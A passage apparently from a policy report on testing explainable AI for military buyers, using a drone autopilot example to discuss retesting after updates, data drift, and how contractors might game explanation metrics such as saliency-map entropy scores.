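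The retesting clause in the drone example is also meant to save operators' time. A computer can rerun the 20 missions on the updated autopilot overnight. If the autopilot fails the same missions as before, what operators have learned probably still holds. If the old version failed in high winds and the new one fails in poor light, operators need new training and a new trial, even if the overall success rate has gone up. Twenty missions are too few to catch every change, so the tester should rerun a much larger set that operators never see.

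Test results can also go out of date even if the system is not updated. CDAO's 2022 briefing *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* warns that performance declines as incoming data change and that adversaries will adapt to a system's weaknesses.

Finally, developers will optimize for whatever the contract measures. They will write pleasant explanations if it measures satisfaction and persuasive ones if it measures agreement. Automatic scores have the same problem. The toolkit now includes an entropy metric, which can be used to score how spread out a saliency map is. A developer could improve such a score by sharpening the map without making it more accurate or useful. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether such scores indicate how well a model will perform on new data.

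The drone requirement is harder to game, but a contractor could still pass it without explaining anything. The contractor could train a second model to predict when the autopilot will fail and display "delegate" or "fly manually." If the predictions were good, operators would choose well, which should satisfy a buyer who cared only about those choices. But the operators would understand the autopilot no better, and would have no other basis for choosing when the second model was wrong. A buyer who wants operators to understand the autopilot should add a second test, in which they predict its success on new missions without seeing explanations or advice.
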